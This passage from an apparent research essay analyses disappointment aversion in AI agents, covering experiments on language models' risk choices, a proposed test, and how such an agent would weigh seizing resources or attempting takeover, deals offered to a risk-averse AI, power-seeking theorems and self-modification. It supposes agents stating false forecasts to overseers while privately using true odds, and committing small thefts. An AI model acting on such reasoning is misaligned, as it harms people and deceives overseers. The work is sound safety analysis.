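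Models can also copy a bias from a description of it. In an experiment in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), GPT-4o and a Qwen model read the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion and then decided whether to accept gambles. The papers estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains, and the models were more averse to losses after reading about a stronger bias. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, so they may simply have been following instructions. But the result shows how a model could be describing human choices when a researcher thinks it is making its own choices.

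Models' choices also depend on personas and wording. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to express fear, the models almost never gambled. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a finding that giving a model a role such as "economist" made its spending choices much less consistent. He suggests testing consistency within one role at a time, since two roles might reasonably call for different preferences. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), effects that prospect theory predicts disappeared when the scenarios were put in purely mathematical form. If disappointment aversion also depended on wording, it would be hard to treat it as a stable preference.

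Models' choices about imaginary money may also be a poor guide to how they act in a task. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens would determine something of value, such as computing power or money for a person, 20 of 42 comparisons showed a reliable change, and in 18 of these the models became more cautious. But nobody gave the models any computing power, and the researchers have not yet tested whether these scores predict risky conduct by agents.

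### Capability and expected utility

In most of this evidence, more capable models and models that reason come closer to maximising expected utility. The coherence argument predicts a trend in this direction, but the details suggest that much of it comes from learning to calculate averages. An agent with a sharply curved utility function can avoid dominated strategies just as well as one that is risk-neutral about money, yet GPT-5.6 settled on the risk-neutral answer, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

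Ge and colleagues compared related versions of openly available models and found that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between those that maximised the average payoff and those that did not. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their answer or saw all the sure amounts together, which both make the calculation easier. Tak and colleagues left the odds of one option unstated, so that the model had no average to calculate. Reasoning models then usually strongly preferred the option with known odds.

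Developers could also train a model to satisfy the axioms directly. Andrews proposes penalising models for inconsistent choices, which requires no human judgement of the right answer. He stresses that a model could pass every consistency test while pursuing a terrible objective. A preference among developers for coherent models would be one of the pressures Grace described, but it would not show that incoherent agents do worse by their own standards. Opus 5 is also a reason not to extrapolate the trend, because it is among the most capable models in its study and one of the least risk-neutral.

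### An experiment that would isolate disappointment

An experiment could use the same gamble as Mikaelson and colleagues, a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The tokens should buy something the agent can use, such as computing time for a later task. The researchers would first pick 0, 9 or 18 at random and tell the agent it will receive that many tokens. Before it has planned any work around that number, they would tell it that the announcement was a mistake and let it choose between the gamble and a sure amount. They would then vary the sure amount until the agent considers it as good as the gamble.

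If the agent maximises expected utility, that amount should be the same after every announcement, however curved its utility function is. The same is true if the agent distorts the gamble's probabilities. But if the announcement sets the agent's reference point, k = 0.8, and utility is proportional to tokens, the results should be as follows.

| Tokens announced | Value of the gamble | Equally good sure amount |
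|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 9.6 |

The agent is most cautious after the middle announcement, when a sure amount can nearly match what it expected. After an announcement of 18, any sure amount near 9 would disappoint it, and only the gamble could prevent that. Anchoring would make the answer rise with the announced number, so a dip in the middle would help to rule it out. As a further check, experimenters could announce the same numbers to other agents as someone else's payment.

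The experiment would not detect an agent that resets its expectations to fit each gamble, as in the straightforward reading of the 1986 model. With k = 0.8, that agent would value the gamble at a sure 6 tokens after every announcement. The researchers could also give the tokens to another system that the agent wants to help, and vary whether the agent ever learns the result. If the agent is avoiding the experience of disappointment, its value for the gamble should rise from 6 to 10 when the result stays hidden. If the value stays at 6, the agent may still be applying a disappointment formula to the gamble itself, and the researchers would need gambles with three or more outcomes to find out.

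Each condition would need many repeated answers, several unfamiliar wordings and no instruction to maximise anything. Researchers should run the test with reasoning on and off, because calculating the average every time could mask a preference that appears when the model answers directly. They should also repeat the test inside a real task, for example by having a coding agent choose between a reliable method and a risky one after seeing different forecasts of the risky method's success.

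## How would a disappointment-averse AI behave differently?

A disappointment-averse AI would usually be more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser with the same goals, and most cautious when its prospects were secure. Suppose that an AI agent can do its job for a sure payment with a utility of 1, or try to seize resources worth 1.2 and end up with nothing if it fails. An expected-utility maximiser makes the attempt if its chance of success, p, is above 1/1.2, or 83.3%. For an agent with k = 0.8, the attempt has an expected basic utility of 1.2p and an expected shortfall of 1.2p(1 − p), so its value is

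1.2p − 0.8 × 1.2p(1 − p) = 0.24p + 0.96p²

This exceeds 1 only if p is above 90.3%.

Now suppose either option may yield nothing for an unrelated reason, such as the developers shutting the agent down first. Each agent makes the attempt only if its chance of success, assuming no shutdown, exceeds the threshold in the table.

| Chance that the agent's choice pays out at all | Expected-utility maximiser | Agent with k = 0.8 |
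|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The independence axiom keeps the expected utility maximiser's threshold constant. The disappointment-averse agent expects to get almost nothing in the last row, so failure can hardly disappoint it. Disappointment aversion therefore restrains an AI least when it expects to be shut down whatever it does.

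The curved D of the 1986 model makes this effect much stronger. With D(h) = 2h³, the agent needs a 95.2% chance of success when the payment is certain, but only about 60% when both options pay out one time in ten. In the second case it is more willing to gamble than the expected-utility maximiser, because the curve makes long shots attractive.

### Disappointment aversion as a safety measure

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes this as a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to have the wrong goals. If such an AI is risk-neutral about resources and has a 50% chance of taking over, we would have to promise it more than half the universe to make it cooperate, whereas a risk-averse AI might settle for a small wage.

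Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which an agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich it is. In the main example, the utility of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. If the AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough for it to prefer the deal to attempting a takeover.

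Disappointment aversion cannot replace that curve. If utility is proportional to resources, an agent with k = 0.8 values a 50% chance of the universe at 30% of the universe. Even with k = 1, the highest value that doesn't violate stochastic dominance, the agent would still demand a quarter. If the k = 0.8 agent thinks the promise has only a 51% chance of being kept, it demands about 97% of the universe, against 98% for a risk-neutral agent, because it now risks disappointment whichever option it takes. Adding k = 0.8 to the CARA agent lowers the necessary offer from $394 to about $343, so the curve is almost entirely responsible for the offer being so small.

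A CARA agent also ignores background risk, meaning any independent gamble that will affect it whatever it chooses. Forethought values this because trainers can then reward the right choices without knowing what else the AI expects to receive. The disappointment-averse agent does not ignore background risk. Suppose an independent coin toss will add 2 to its utility or subtract 2 from it. The toss alone then determines whether the agent ends up above or below its reference point, and the expected shortfall is 1 whether it takes the payment or tries to seize resources. Its threshold falls from 90.3% to 83.3%, the same as the maximiser's.

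Researchers have begun to train models towards CARA. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. The models became substantially more risk-averse, and in two of them the trait carried over to unfamiliar kinds of decision better than it did after training on worked examples. But all four also came to favour short-term rewards more, and one was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

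Training of this kind could produce disappointment aversion by mistake. Dhoot and colleagues illustrate the target, a CARA agent, with one that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, and a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. A disappointment-averse agent with k = 0.8 and utility proportional to money makes the same choices, since it values the gambles at $30 and $360. The two agents choose differently at higher stakes. One test question offers an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000, each with a loss of $70,000 otherwise. The CARA agent takes the first gamble. The disappointment-averse agent values the first at about $4,800 and the second at about $547,000, so it takes the second.

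Testing at high stakes is therefore essential, because a takeover would have the highest stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Kristina Zhang and colleagues train a small model to be cautious in low-stakes gambles. Forethought reports that this caution extended substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

The CARA agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so it is a cautious expected-utility maximiser. Other safety proposals give up some of the axioms, but not independence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops completeness and continuity, partly so that an instruction to shut down can outrank any amount of success at a task.

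### Which arguments about power-seeking survive?

A disappointment-averse agent still ranks every lottery and pursues goals, so most of the reasons to want power apply to it. Tarsney assumes throughout that agents maximise expected utility, but several of his results hold under weaker assumptions.

He measures power by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about, and asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent should be at least as likely to choose the larger one, because it can ignore any options it doesn't want. This step doesn't require the independence axiom, but it does require that the agent can trust its own later choices. A sophisticated agent that resets its expectations may pay to have an option removed, as it did in the two-step Allais draw.

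Tarsney also proves that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger position, and this step does need independence. His proof uses the fact that, for any extra lottery, some expected-utility maximiser would like it best. Suppose the smaller position offers a choice between outcome A for sure and an even chance of B or C. The larger one adds a lottery with a 50% chance of A, 24% of B and 26% of C. If A, B and C have utilities of 0, −1 and 1, an expected-utility maximiser values the first two options at 0 and the new one at 0.02. But an agent with k = 0.8 always likes either A or the even chance of B or C at least as much as the new lottery, whatever utilities it assigns to the three outcomes.

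Dominance is enough when the larger position allows an improvement on every lottery in the smaller one. The agent can then move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which an agent with k of at most 1 always prefers. Tarsney infers that an expected-utility maximiser will run some risk to reach such a position. The disappointment-averse agent will too, but it accepts a smaller risk. In the opening example, it tolerates a 9.7% chance of failure, while the maximiser tolerates 16.7%.

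Tarsney compares positions that lead to different outcomes by relabelling the outcomes. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, the agent is as likely to prefer a position to its relabelled copy as the reverse. This is true if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, even for a disappointment-averse agent, because swapping two utilities swaps the values of the matching lotteries.

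But the claim can fail for both kinds of agent when the labels rotate, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. For example, one option might give a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B, while the other gives a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of C. If the agent wants only one of the three outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants, it prefers the second option two times out of three.

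Tarsney thinks these results are most predictive for agents with near-absolute power, and disappointment aversion could make matters worse there. An expected-utility maximiser values raising a 90% chance of 1.2 to a certainty at 0.12. The agent with k = 0.8 values it at 0.206, because certainty also removes the risk of disappointment. Once such an agent controlled most of what it wanted, it would give up more than the maximiser would to remove the remaining uncertainty, including any that came from people who could still overrule it.

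The agent is also more drawn to powers that protect it from bad outcomes. In one of Tarsney's examples, with three possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other two equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. If the middle outcome's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between the worst and the best, an expected-utility maximiser rules out the worst outcome 67% of the time, and an agent with k = 0.8 does so 73% of the time.

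Tarsney counts information as a form of power, but it is an exception because a disappointment-averse agent that resets its expectations may give something up to avoid it.

A separate argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of rational choice. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) imagine that the video game character Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If death has the highest utility for him, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes him go for the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes him go for the apple. Every assignment of utilities that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival. They prove that this kind of counting works for any decision rule that such swaps can redirect.

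The disappointment formula is such a rule because it takes utilities as an input and treats all outcomes alike. Even agents that minimise their average reward tend to stay alive, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But these results concern how many possible goals lead to such behaviour, and they do not show which goals training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli present the application of their theorems to real agents as speculative.

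### The incentive to expect little

An agent that can influence its own reference point has a reason to set it low. With accurate expectations, a 10% chance of 1.2 is worth 0.0336, as in the second Allais pair. If the agent expects to get nothing, it cannot be disappointed, and the same chance is worth the full 0.12.

Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, point out that Bell's theory is incomplete because it implies that everyone would want to be as pessimistic as possible. Their agents also enjoy looking forward to good results. After choosing a lottery, an agent picks its beliefs about the outcome. Optimism makes the wait more pleasant but a bad result more disappointing, so the agent picks the beliefs that best balance these effects, using the true odds to work out how likely disappointment is.

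The resulting preferences satisfy stochastic dominance but violate independence, and with suitable utilities they produce the Allais choices. In a simple investment problem, the agent takes less risk than an expected-utility maximiser. Its expectations rise when the odds improve or when it values anticipation more. Gollier and Muermann note that a longer wait also raises them, because the agent has more time to enjoy the prospect.

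The pleasure of anticipation stops the agent from always expecting the worst, but it does not make its forecasts accurate. Suppose an agent with k = 0.8 gains 0.2 units of utility from anticipation for each unit it expects. If it wins the prize with probability p, it loses an average of 0.8(1 − p) units to disappointment for each unit it expects. It therefore does best to be certain of losing if p is below 75% and certain of winning if p is above 75%. Gollier and Muermann's smoother assumptions allow expectations in between, but nothing in their model makes these match the true odds.

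The source of an AI's reference point matters to anyone who relies on its forecasts. Suppose developers measure a coding agent's disappointment at failure against the chance of success it stated. The agent then gains by stating 0% for every task, while privately using accurate odds to decide what to do. Users might abandon tasks that were likely to succeed. If the agent also enjoyed looking forward to success, it might give a more optimistic forecast for a project due next year than for an equally risky one due tomorrow.

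Sincere pessimism would also lead to bad choices. An agent that really believed its 10% chance was 0% would sell that chance for almost nothing. To gain from low expectations without choosing badly, an agent would have to keep two sets of probabilities, and people may see only the false one.

The 1986 formula avoids this problem by calculating the reference point from the actual odds. Developers could imitate it by taking the reference point from a separate estimate that the agent cannot influence, and by rewarding the agent's own forecasts only for accuracy. The agent would still have a reason to avoid some kinds of information.

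Other people could also manipulate the agent's expectations. In the opening example, suppose the developers promise a payment worth 1.2 and then offer only 1. If the agent still measures results against the promise, the payment falls short by 0.2 and is worth 0.84. An attempt to seize 1.2 that succeeds with probability p is worth 1.2p − 0.96(1 − p), which is more than 0.84 if p is above 83.3%. If the developers had promised 1 and paid 1, the threshold under the same rule would have been 90%. A developer who wants the agent to stay cautious should therefore promise no more than it will pay.

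### What would the agent make of itself?

A capable disappointment-averse AI may be able to rewrite its own dispositions, but by its own standards it usually has no reason to turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser. Before the two-step Allais draw, an agent with k = 0.8 can compare three possible successors. A successor that maximised expected basic utility, or one that reset its expectations, would take the gamble when the choice arrived, which makes the whole plan worth 0.9948 to the present agent. A successor that followed the whole-plan rule would take the sure option, which is worth 1. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.0052 in value to become the successor that follows the whole-plan rule.

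The same holds in any decision tree. Every successor carries out some plan, and the whole-plan successor carries out the one that the present agent values most. An agent that rewrites itself this way therefore stops changing its mind, but it still makes the Allais choices and so still violates independence.

The answer is different if k represents an unpleasant feeling. Deleting the feeling would raise the value of the risky option in the first Allais pair from 0.9948 to 1.01, above that of the sure million. It would also be simpler than keeping expectations low. An agent that could delete the feeling would become an expected-utility maximiser because it would enjoy life more, even if nobody threatened it with a money pump. An agent that cares about the shape of the gamble but feels nothing would get no such relief from deleting k.

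The agent's choice also depends on when it chooses. Once the 89 tickets are out of the draw, an agent that has reset its expectations prefers the gamble. It might still commit to carrying out the plans it makes from then on, but it has no reason to adopt the plan it would have made before the draw.

### Updateless choice

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of ideal agents, thinks that an agent should follow the plan it would have made earlier, even if it never actually made one. In a 2022 comment on the LessWrong post *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he calls the concept of expected utility maximisation "a mistake". His alternative is an updateless agent, which chooses a policy covering everything it might observe and keeps to it whatever it observes. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns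 that they did not occur. He finds this assumption in Yudkowsky's discussion of the Allais gambles, where the agent sees how a coin landed and then considers only the outcomes that are still possible.

Garrabrant holds that agents that are stable under reflection are updateless. An agent that expects to change its mind after an observation has a reason to prevent this beforehand, as the disappointment-averse agent does before the Allais draw. The whole-plan rule is updateless in this sense because the agent keeps counting the 89 tickets after they are ruled out.

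*On The Independence Axiom* discusses a contrary 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that chooses among complete plans, and defends independence by comparing choices with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, the action should already look more attractive.

The whole-plan agent violates this principle. In the Allais draw, both plans pay the same if one of the 89 tickets comes up. If none does, the gamble is better when considered on its own, yet the agent prefers the safe plan at the start. Ihor concedes that Fallenstein's argument is correct if one accepts the picture of a reasoner outside time. But the whole-plan agent also makes a single choice among complete plans, so that picture does not by itself establish independence. One must also assume that what happens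 on some tickets cannot affect the value of what happens on others, which is the point in dispute.

Updateless choice also doesn't require an agent to violate independence, since an expected-utility maximiser sticks to its plans too. Garrabrant's argument removes one reason for accepting independence, but it isn't a reason to violate it.

### Repeated gambles and competition

Repetition can push a disappointment-averse agent towards expected utility even if nobody exploits the agent. As *On The Independence Axiom* recounts, Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent without the independence axiom should still come to care only about averages if it faces many independent gambles whose results add up. Suppose the agent with k = 0.8 can repeatedly choose between a sure 1 and an 85% chance of 1.2. It values a single gamble at 0.898, so it refuses it. A package of 100 such gambles has an expected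 basic utility of 102 and an expected shortfall of only about 1.7, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The agent values this package at about 100.6, more than the 100 it would get by taking the sure 1 every time. It starts to prefer the gambles when a package contains roughly 50 of them.

This works only if the agent judges the gambles together. If it forms a new expectation for each one, it refuses all 100. The whole-plan rule, which protects it from money pumps, also makes it willing to take many small risks. The same could happen with 100 copies of an AI that each face one gamble and care about the total. Forethought notes that this doesn't happen with CARA agents, because if they dislike each of a set of independent gambles, they dislike the whole set.

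Ihor replies to Armstrong that many gambles compound instead of adding up, and that the long-run growth rate then matters more than the average. But our disappointment-averse agent can still accept a gamble with a high average and a negative long-run growth rate. Suppose that its resources grow by 50% or shrink by 40% in each round, with equal chances, and that its utility is proportional to its resources. After 100 rounds, its resources have grown 131-fold on average, but the typical result is a loss of more than 99%. An agent that maximises long-run growth refuses to play. With k = 0.8, the value of a lottery with no negative outcomes is at least a fifth of its expected basic utility, so the disappointment-averse agent values 100 rounds at more than 26 times its starting resources, and plays.

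A disappointment-averse AI might be willing to commit many small thefts, because the risks average out over repeated attempts, but still be cautious about trying to take over the world. The risk of a takeover attempt is harder to average out, because the AI may get only one chance and copies that follow the same plan may all succeed or fail together.

Competition could favour expected-utility maximisers because they collect more on average. Training that scores an agent by its average reward selects for them directly. In the opening example, though, the disappointment-averse agent loses at most 0.084 on average by being cautious, and only when the chance of success is between 83.3% and 90.3%. How fast competition would remove disappointment aversion depends on how often such choices arise.

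A high average return does not guarantee survival. Suppose many agents each stake everything they own in every round, with an 85% chance of multiplying it by 1.2 and a 15% chance of losing it all. After 20 rounds, fewer than 4% of the gamblers have anything left, but the gamblers as a group own almost 50% more than the same number of agents that never gambled. Competition therefore favours the gamblers if it rewards total resources, and the cautious agents if it rewards staying in business.
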